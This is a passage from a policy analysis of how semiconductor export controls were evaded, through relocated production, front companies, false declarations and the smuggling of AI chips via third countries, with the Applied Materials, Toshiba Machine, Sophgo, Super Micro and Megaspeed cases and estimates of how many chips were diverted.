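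"Simply relocated" overstates what happened. Some Japanese companies expanded abroad, South Korean buyers found other suppliers, and some licensed trade from Japan continued. No one tested whether a rule like the American one would have changed the outcome. Such a rule might have applied to Japanese affiliates in South Korea or Belgium, but it would have done much less to restrict a South Korean company with its own process.

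### From chemicals to chipmaking machines

The same legal mechanism applies directly to allied controls. CSIS presents relocation as a risk, not as something Japanese and Dutch toolmakers have already done.

A Chinese fab has more to gain from a foreign supplier's relocation than Samsung did, because it has fewer alternatives. Samsung was using South Korean hydrogen fluoride within 15 months of the controls, but a Chinese fab cannot replace a foreign machine nearly as fast. The six largest toolmakers are American, Japanese or Dutch. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, although another estimate is 15 percent. Nearly all of this Chinese-made equipment was for older chips. China has been slow to catch up more because the machines are complex than because export controls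 are strict.

Moving production is harder for the supplier, however. In 2019 Japanese firms could expand inside the country that the controls targeted. But a Japanese toolmaker that wanted to build its listed machines in China might need a licence to send the technology there, so it would more likely choose a third country. Even that move may need a licence if the technology is also listed.

A fab uses up hydrogen fluoride and soon needs more, but a machine lasts for years, which made stockpiling machines worthwhile in 2023. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Buying machines before a new list takes effect can be easier than persuading the supplier to move production.

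How much reason a firm has to relocate depends on licence policy. The Japanese chemical firms faced delay and uncertainty, but they could still get licences. A toolmaker facing a presumption of denial stands to lose the whole sale. American companies therefore have more reason to relocate than Japanese ones, because Japan's government reviews applications without that presumption.

### American tools from Asian factories

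Southeast Asia was an important source of chipmaking machines before the United States restricted SMIC. In 2018 South Korea imported about $1.2 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore, nearly a tenth of its imports of such equipment, at an average of $1.6 million per machine, according to the trade data in Makioka and Zhang. None of the six largest toolmakers is Singaporean, so much of this equipment probably came from foreign companies' plants in Singapore, though some may only have passed through. Companies with plants in the region have somewhere to move production when a government imposes a control.

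Applied Materials, one of the three largest American toolmakers, already split production of its ion implanters between the United States and Asia. These machines fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. The company made the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts. The outer enclosure and the unit that connects the implanter to the rest of the factory came from Asia, and the company shipped them to China from Singapore. An implanter could not run safely without these two parts. They did not need a US licence, even when the customer was SMIC, because they were made abroad and no US rule on foreign-made products covered them at the time.

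The Gloucester modules, however, were made in the United States. The law firm Fenwick explains that foreign-made products of this kind fell under US jurisdiction only if controlled American content made up more than 25 percent of them. To sell implanters to SMIC without a licence, Applied Materials would have had to make the modules abroad.

### How Applied Materials moved its final assembly to South Korea

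BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how the company tried to relocate production. SMIC, a large customer, had bought 180 machines from Applied for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020, mostly without needing a licence. In spring 2020 Applied's trade compliance group, expecting restrictions on customers with military links, began planning a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would start building the modules, then ship them with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea, where workers would finish and test them before sending them to China.

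On 25 September 2020 BIS notified the company that sales of certain items to SMIC, including implanters, now needed a licence because of the risk of military use. The next day a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. On 18 December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the licence requirement to all items under US jurisdiction.

Applied Materials sought licences to ship directly from Gloucester but did not wait for the answers. It expanded the South Korean plant, which had refurbished implanters, and made its first dual-build shipment in March 2021. By 3 June 2022 it had sent SMIC the equipment for 54 implanters, worth about $118.5 million. Two further attempts, in November 2020 and July 2022, brought the total to 56 violations and about $126.3 million.

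The company believed that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the modules into foreign products. Its compliance software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever an order met their checklist for substantial transformation, which relied heavily on hours of labour. Substantial transformation is a concept from customs law and does not appear in the export control regulations. BIS concluded that the modules had remained American. Production had begun in the United States, and nearly all the parts had come from Gloucester. For the larger implanters, one module was simply stored in South Korea, unchanged, before it went on to China.

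The 25 percent threshold did not help either, because it applies only to foreign-made products. A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that BIS apparently believed the implanters would have failed that test too.

In February 2026 Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300. BIS (2026) said this was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, and the second-largest penalty it had ever imposed. The company must carry out two audits, and BIS can suspend its export privileges for three years if the company fails to meet the terms. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible have left the company. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action, according to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce.

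The case falls between lawful avoidance and deliberate evasion. BIS accepts that the company misunderstood the law, and a company trying to hide its trade with SMIC would be unlikely to keep asking the US government for licences to continue it. Still, Applied Materials created the process for a single restricted customer and kept supplying implanters to all its other customers from Gloucester. Given the stakes, it had strong reason to ask BIS for a ruling before relying on its own reading of the law.

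The company was also under commercial pressure. Losing the implanter sales would have cost it $112–150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business more than $1 billion. In January 2021 a manager warned that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". The company knew that foreign rivals could quickly supply most of what it sold to SMIC. If their governments had also restricted sales to SMIC, the company would have had less reason to hurry. The fine was about 1 percent of the company's 2022 revenue and came more than three years after the last shipment. It also left SMIC with the implanters, which SMIC had described as the bottleneck in expanding one of its plants.

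A list of named buyers alone would not have prevented this either. SMIC was already on such a list, and the implanters had needed no licence for China before BIS restricted SMIC. The dispute was over whether US law still applied to a machine finished in South Korea.

BIS won that argument on narrow facts. In its order, it stressed that few or no parts reached South Korea from outside the United States. A toolmaker that bought most of its parts in Asia, built the machine there from the start and kept controlled American content below the threshold would have had a much better case in 2021. BIS has since made that route harder by adding a foreign direct product rule for certain foreign-made equipment going to SMIC.

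## Purchases through front companies and false declarations

A restricted buyer can change the description of a sale instead of where the product comes from. Export paperwork describes the item, the buyer and the final user, and a false description of any of them can make a forbidden sale look lawful. Sometimes the exporter deceives the government, as Toshiba Machine did in the 1980s. In the more recent chip cases, the buyer usually deceives the exporter or benefits from the exporter's failure to ask questions.

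### What a seller can know

Suppose an American toolmaker receives an order from a new Chinese customer. Its staff check the customer's name and address against the Entity List, then ask what the machine will do and where it will be installed. A front company passes the name check because it isn't listed, and it answers the questions falsely. If the machine needs a licence only because of its actual user, and the seller has no reason to doubt the answers, the seller can ship it without breaking the law.

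CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so most of the checking falls to the companies that want to make the sale. These companies lose no revenue if the goods are diverted. According to CSIS, the chip company had already received its full price in every AI chip smuggling scheme that reporters have described. Only the risk of a penalty gave it a financial reason to check more carefully, and the largest administrative penalty BIS had imposed by late 2024 was $300 million, in a Chinese AI chip market worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

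In December 2024 BIS added eight red flags that sellers of chipmaking equipment and other covered goods must resolve before shipping. One is an order for advanced-node equipment from a factory that does not make advanced chips. Another is a request to ship production equipment to a distributor that has no factory, which leaves the final user uncertain. CSIS welcomed the additions but found it disheartening that they had taken two years.

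Red flags catch careless front companies. They are much less useful against a working factory that orders a plausible number of machines it could use itself, then passes some on. They are also public, so a buyer can read them and prepare an order that raises none.

An exporter in doubt can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, a letter that may confirm, for example, that a particular plant does not make advanced chips. BIS rarely publishes these letters, and industry sources told CSIS that the letters had greatly expanded legal equipment sales to China. An opinion is unreliable if the facts behind it are false, and Toshiba Machine got a comparable assurance from the Japanese government by supplying false information.

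### Toshiba Machine's disguised milling machines

During the Cold War, the United States, Japan and 14 other allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep a common list of goods that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The list included milling machines that could control movement along more than two axes at once, which a factory needs to cut complex curved surfaces such as propeller blades.

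Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics company Toshiba held 50.8 percent, had been selling machine tools to the Soviet Union since 1975, after the oil crisis reduced demand elsewhere. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* summarises an inquiry that Toshiba commissioned from an American law firm. In the mid-1970s Toshiba Machine refused a Soviet request for advanced milling machines, and a French competitor then apparently filled the order. When Soviet officials raised the subject again in 1979 and 1980, the company's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business".

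Toshiba Machine's sale to the shipyard in Leningrad went through three trading organisations. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Tekmashimport, a Soviet body with links to the KGB, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, and C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, acted as export broker. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, Wako Koeki knew about the deception but C. Itoh apparently did not.

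| Shipped | What the Soviet Union bought | Price | What Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Four nine-axis propeller milling machines, each two storeys high | $17.4 million | Two-axis boring and drilling machines for a civilian electricity project |
| 1984 | Four smaller five-axis milling machines | $10.7 million | Drilling machines |

For the first shipment, the company changed the model name from MBP 110 to TDP 70/110 and fitted a controller that could handle only two axes. It then obtained a certificate from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), METI's predecessor, that the machine was not on the control list. Kongsberg, a state-owned company in Norway, supplied the real controllers and told the Norwegian government that they were for less capable machines. Kongsberg employees restored the machines' full functions in Leningrad. Japan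 and Norway had therefore approved the machine and the real controllers separately, and neither government had an application for the combination that the Soviet Union was buying.

The Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) explains why the fraud worked. MITI officials normally assumed "that truth is written in all the application forms", and they trusted a big trading company such as C. Itoh. If C. Itoh really did not know about the fraud, its good name and its innocence both made it more convincing.

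The first attempts to expose the scheme failed. A Wako Koeki employee reported the sales to COCOM in December 1985. MITI tried to check Toshiba Machine's false declaration in early 1986 by questioning the company, but executives kept to a common story while employees burned records in the factory's furnaces. CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an American intelligence officer's personal account, records that the Japanese government rejected US allegations twice that year, the second time using information that Toshiba had supplied. The scheme was exposed only in spring 1987, after a newspaper report led to a police investigation. Police seized documents and diaries and questioned one employee for 22 days.

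### What changed in Japanese law

The criminal penalties were small. In March 1988 the court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences of ten months and one year. The Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the three-year time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had run out. The convictions were instead for supplying replacement cutter heads and software for the machines in mid-1984. MITI's one-year ban on the company's exports to communist countries cost far more, over $100 million by one estimate.

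The scandal also exposed a weakness in the law. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court had ruled that MITI could restrict exports only for economic reasons, after MITI refused to let the organisers of a trade fair in China export 19 of nearly 3,000 exhibits. MITI kept enforcing the COCOM list anyway, and exporters rarely objected. A study by the Washington firm Nomos Corporation describes how the 1987 amendments gave the ministry explicit power to restrict exports on peace-and-security grounds, a power Japan used again in 2023.

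The amendments also raised both the maximum prison sentence and the time limit for prosecution from three years to five, and made attempted violations punishable. MITI increased its export control staff from 40 to 103. Nearly 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes, and MITI had approved almost 700 of these programmes by the time of the study.

These changes made lying riskier and gave officials more time to look for it. But MITI still issued certificates for goods that an exporter described as uncontrolled, and the study found that Japan had no formal power over goods after they left the country. Japan had strengthened its checks on Japanese exporters, who had lied in this case. More thorough internal compliance only partly addresses the risk that a foreign buyer will deceive an honest Japanese supplier.

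### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

A quieter propeller makes a submarine harder to find. A White House statement from September 1987 linked the nine-axis machines to the Soviet programme to quiet submarines (Reagan Library, 1987). The Pentagon said undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Other estimates went as high as $100 billion, and a range that wide suggests nobody could measure the harm reliably.

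The timing is the main difficulty. The Leningrad factory had only two of the machines installed by December 1983, so they cannot explain quieter submarines already at sea by then. *Toshiba*, a Los Angeles Times report from September 1987, quoted a US government source as saying that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". By March 1988, the newspaper was reporting that US authorities had contradicted one another on this point.

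Toshiba employees also said they had seen a French machine in the same factory milling a "very twisted propeller" suitable for quiet submarines. Toshiba was fighting a proposed ban on its American sales, so it had an obvious interest in blaming someone else. On the American side, the CIA officer wrote that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for sharp increases in submarine funding. The Tokyo court found no proof that the transaction had interfered with international peace and security.

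The machines probably added to the Soviet Union's ability to make good propellers, and the second, smaller type was reportedly better suited to submarines than the first. The public evidence does not establish that they produced a quiet Soviet fleet. The more secure finding for export controls is that a government approved a prohibited export because it accepted the exporter's description of the machine, even though it had a precise list, a named destination and a licensing office.

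### American chips and the Chinese military before October 2022

Before October 2022, the United States blocked only direct chip sales to the Chinese military. A military unit could therefore often obtain American chips without a false declaration, by buying them from a Chinese company that had bought them lawfully. CSIS concludes that the policy ended direct sales but was mostly ineffective against sales through shell companies.

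The most detailed public evidence from that period comes from *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The study examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 chips suitable for training AI systems. Four American companies, Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, had designed nearly all of them. The study also looked for contracts for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei, and found none.

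All the contracts for American-designed chips went to Chinese intermediaries. The researchers identified seven of them, none of which appeared on the Entity List or the US list of military end users. Probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence from any government. Most were graphics processors, which were not controlled at the time. The US rule on military end users also did little to restrict these sales, because it did not cover chips made abroad and shipped from outside the United States, and the factories for these designs were mostly in Taiwan and South Korea.

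Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022) reported that China's military used "intermediaries and dummy corporations". The contracts are clearer evidence of intermediaries than of dummy corporations. A supplier that wins a military tender may be a shell company or an ordinary reseller with many customers. An ordinary reseller did not have to lie to anyone, and its American supplier might not have known where the chips were going.

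The sample is also very small. An average of four chips per contract is enough for a laboratory or a few servers, whereas the largest AI data centres had as many as 100,000 chips by late 2024. CSET presents the study as a limited view, based on what the Chinese military chose to publish. It omits secret purchases and cases in which the military bought a finished AI system from a university or private company that already had the chips. The 97 chips establish that a route existed, but not how many chips went through it or how much difference it made to Chinese weapons.

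The researchers doubted that adding the suppliers to a list would achieve much. They compared it to "whack-a-mole", because chips are hard to trace and the military could choose among many vendors. They also opposed a complete embargo, which they expected to alienate Taiwan and South Korea and cost American chip designers billions of dollars a year. They preferred to control chips by their technical features, with allied support. The October 2022 controls took roughly this approach for the most powerful chips, and applied to every buyer in China.

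Intermediaries remained important afterwards. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies and institutions, including shell companies, commercial resellers and firms that rent out computing power. Some sellers hid American chips inside servers they described as domestic. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that military units and academies requested specific models 540 times. Nearly half of those requests were for two Nvidia chips now under export control.

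These figures cover 2019 to 2025, so some of the requests came before the controls, and a tender does not show whether the buyer received the goods. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

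The suppliers that the United States has put on the Entity List include Sitonholy, an established distributor. It was among a few "elite-level" Nvidia data centre partners in China, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, and its listing cut Chinese customers off from one of the country's largest channels for Nvidia processors. A distributor like this has a reputation, staff and supply contracts that it cannot quickly transfer to a new name. Lists of named buyers therefore work better against established firms than against shell companies, which have no assets beyond their registration.

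### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. In 2020 the United States barred it from making Huawei-designed chips, on the grounds that its production relies heavily on American equipment. Huawei could still design an advanced AI processor, but to have TSMC make it, Huawei needed someone else to place the order.

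In October 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency hardware company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In early November the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping China any chips used in AI applications.

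CSIS describes TSMC's customers in this affair as "Huawei shell companies", but Sophgo had its own business and products, which would have made its orders look more credible than those of a newly registered firm. A separate CSIS report from March 2025 cited unnamed sources for an estimate that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies, so that would be enough for about a million processors, before any losses in assembly. No public count confirms the figure. If it is roughly right, this one customer account mattered far more than the 97 chips in the Chinese military's published contracts.

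Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so a name check would have stopped an order from Huawei itself, but the order to TSMC came from a company that was not on the list. Unlike a seller of etching tools, however, a foundry such as TSMC receives the complete layout of the chip, so it can tell a large AI processor from a phone chip whoever the customer claims to be.

The US government based its response on that knowledge. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the US government has approved the chip's designer, or if a trusted company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer transistors than a set limit, initially 30 billion in most cases. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List the same week.

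Before the presumption, TSMC could make the chip unless it had reason to suspect the customer, so an honest seller that asked few questions could go ahead. Under the rule, it needs evidence that the chip is harmless. A front company can still lie about who it is, but that is no longer enough to get the chip made, because a second company has to vouch for the physical chip and would risk its own trusted status by giving a false figure. The same approach would be much harder to apply to dual-purpose tools, because no physical measurement of an etcher, comparable to a chip's transistor count, shows which factory will use it.

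### Buyers for Huawei, SMIC and YMTC

Chinese chipmakers have reportedly also used other companies' names to buy production equipment. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei, the memory chipmaker YMTC and others had built a network of shell companies and partner firms in China, and that these firms obtained American equipment and components by deceiving exporters.

Some of the reported fronts are entire factories. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group, that Huawei had acquired at least two existing chip plants and was building at least three more. If the plants operated under other companies' names, they could order American machines that Huawei could not. A seller who visited would find a real production line and engineers who needed the equipment, and might see nothing to connect the plant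 with Huawei.

The United States put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022 with unusually broad restrictions. CSIS's industry sources said that the company's network could still acquire most American equipment through other firms, the most important being XMC, a known YMTC subsidiary that also makes memory chips. The Entity List entry named YMTC but not XMC, so a seller could know that YMTC owned XMC and still not need a licence because of that ownership. The suspended Affiliates Rule was an attempt to close this gap.

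BIS listed XMC only in December 2024, two years after its parent, YMTC. BIS cited a significant risk that XMC would become involved in advanced-node production, but did not publicly accuse it of buying for YMTC. An exception to the listing lets XMC keep buying some less advanced equipment without a licence. CSIS doubts that a listing with this exception would stop XMC from acquiring machines for older chips and later putting them to other uses.

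XMC was one of 140 organisations that BIS listed that month, some because of a risk that they would divert goods to companies such as Huawei and SMIC. Most of the others were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. Registering a company takes much less time than gathering evidence against it and getting several government departments to agree to list it. CSIS observes that the Biden administration updated its chip controls about once a year, while Chinese shell companies and smugglers could respond quickly.

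The public evidence for these networks is weaker than for Toshiba Machine or Sophgo. It comes largely from unnamed people in the industry, and no court judgment, seized diary or dismantled chip supports their accounts. Restricted companies also obtained some equipment without using fronts. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a US congressional report, found that customers in China spent $38 billion with five leading American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Some restricted Chinese chip companies were among the toolmakers' top customers under their own names. The committee counts companies as "restricted" even if they are only on US investment or military-company lists, so many of these sales may not have needed an export licence.

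SMIC does not need a front company to buy an unlisted Japanese machine with no apparent link to weapons. It can order in its own name and truthfully state what it will make, and no Japanese official will review the sale.

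## Resale through third countries

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for every buyer in China of the most powerful AI chips. Front companies inside China became much less useful for buying these chips, and buyers needed fronts abroad instead. Until November 2026, a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent could order the same chips without a licence, and someone could then ship them on to China. AI chips are therefore the main test of how well a country-wide rule works by itself.

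### From a lawful order to a Chinese buyer

A typical scheme starts with a broker who has a customer in China. The broker finds or sets up a company in a third country that could plausibly want AI servers, the computers that house the chips. That company orders the servers and declares itself the final user. After delivery, someone repacks them and sends them to China. This re-export needs a US licence, but nobody applies for one.

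If the exporter knew from the start that the goods would be resold to a restricted country, the first shipment was illegal too, but its paperwork may look just like that of an honest sale. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. The papers appeared valid when the goods left because exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time.

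Sellers inside China can operate more openly because Chinese law does not forbid trade in these chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by an American research group. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. The markup makes AI computing more expensive in China even when export controls fail to keep the chips out, but it also makes smuggling more profitable.

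The trade started small. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year, mostly through independent entrepreneurs. It expected larger networks to follow. The United States then gave buyers more reason to use them when it extended the controls in October 2023 and, in April 2025, required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025.

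### How many chips reached China?

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Both inputs are very uncertain, and Epoch AI, which reused them, gives ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the highest gives 1.8 million.

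CNAS also looked at the stock that sellers advertised online, which implied a total of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in December 2024. It considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they do not have, and two dealers can advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI's estimate from April 2026 covers everything up to the end of 2025. It counts in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power, and arrives at a median of 660,000 with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two calculations:

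- The first adds up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which come to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduces the total for false or exaggerated allegations and raises it for cases that nobody detected. The median is about 530,000.
- The second estimates sales inside China with a version of the CNAS model. The median is about 700,000.

The first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes 25 percent, within a range of 10 to 80 percent, and bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The calculation also depends on the alleged Super Micro and Megaspeed diversions, which make up almost nine tenths of the recorded total. Only the Super Micro case has led to charges. If Megaspeed's missing chips never went to China, the recorded total falls by about two fifths.

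An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk has made a third estimate. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of all three, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total to end of 2025, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
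| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices Epoch AI uses for the Super Micro servers, a gap of just over $3 billion would be roughly 180,000 H100 equivalents passing through one country. Some of the gap may not reflect diversion, since importing countries often record where goods were made and exporting countries often record where they went next. Still, the gap makes the lowest estimates hard to believe.

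### Smuggled chips compared with other supply

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100 equivalents through lawful imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total on the median estimate, and more than half at the top of the range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger total of about 2.7 million, which includes Western cloud computing that Chinese companies use remotely. The same smuggled chips would be about a quarter of that total.

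China also lawfully imported almost $18 billion of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction, with as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s. Smugglers had probably delivered about three times as much computing power by the end of 2025. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip, so looser American rules did not necessarily lead to lawful imports replacing smuggled chips.

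Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The higher figure depends partly on smuggled memory, so China's domestic production also relies in part on diversion.

The median estimate is that the chips that got past the country-wide rule made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, roughly as much as the American company xAI had. Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought more chips, at lower prices, in an open market, but none of these estimates measures the purchases that the rule prevented. The evidence suggests that the rule was partly effective, making chips scarcer and more expensive but leaving a large illegal supply.

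### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The Justice Department said that between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China. $160 million would buy more than 6,000 chips at about $25,000 each. The value in an indictment or a press release can therefore be several times the value of the chips that arrived.

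The largest case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Steven Chang, Willy Sun and Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to divert servers assembled in the United States (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors value the scheme at about $2.5 billion. The indictment alleges that an intermediary company bought far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers sent most of them on to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025.

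The alleged deception continued after delivery. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during an inspection in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were non-working dummies and the real servers had already left for China. A recording from that December allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a US government inspection.

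AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. The plea agreement requires Sun to give evidence if prosecutors ask. Sentencing is due in September 2027. Sun's plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, or Chang, who remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

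In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, also charged nine people over the sale of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure", and describes the case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

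Smaller schemes needed less effort. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges in Florida against four people over exports of Nvidia chips. The nominal buyer was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors said had never completed a property deal.

Under the country-wide rule, prosecutors do not have to identify the final Chinese user in such cases. But the rule gives officials no reason to examine a first sale that needs no licence, and the chips may be gone by the time they inspect the buyer.

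The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes this gap for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, except for most buyers with American headquarters. However, an American address does not rule out diversion. ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned firms based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

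### The dispute over Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia, is the other large entry in Epoch AI's count, though nobody has proved that any of its processors were diverted. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites.

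The missing 50,000 processors may be in China, but some may have been in storage and others may have arrived after Nvidia counted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia said that investigators had "debunked" the claims in 2025.

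That position became harder to defend in November 2026, when the US government confirmed a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported. The investigation began in 2024, and American officials carried out an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

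On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted that Huang had long denied this. He insisted that Nvidia had followed the export rules and said the diversion happened far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that he also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

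Huang's account weakens the earlier reassurances. He said that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, and that Nvidia had the impression Megaspeed did not want it to look in every box. Inspectors cannot confirm that nothing is missing if they leave boxes closed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025. Senators also questioned Huang's judgement because he had not told Nvidia's board about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He denied giving her sensitive information.

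Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after being put on Nvidia's no-sale list, according to Bloomberg findings cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Other companies sell servers containing Nvidia's chips, so a customer that Nvidia refuses to supply may still get them that way. A government listing would bind those sellers too.

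Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear on 17 December. Congress is also considering further chip controls, while others propose checking where chips are after delivery.

### Would the same route work for machines?

SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials before the restrictions, whereas Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors in under three years. An inspector can visit 180 machines, and their maker usually knows where each one went because it helped install them.

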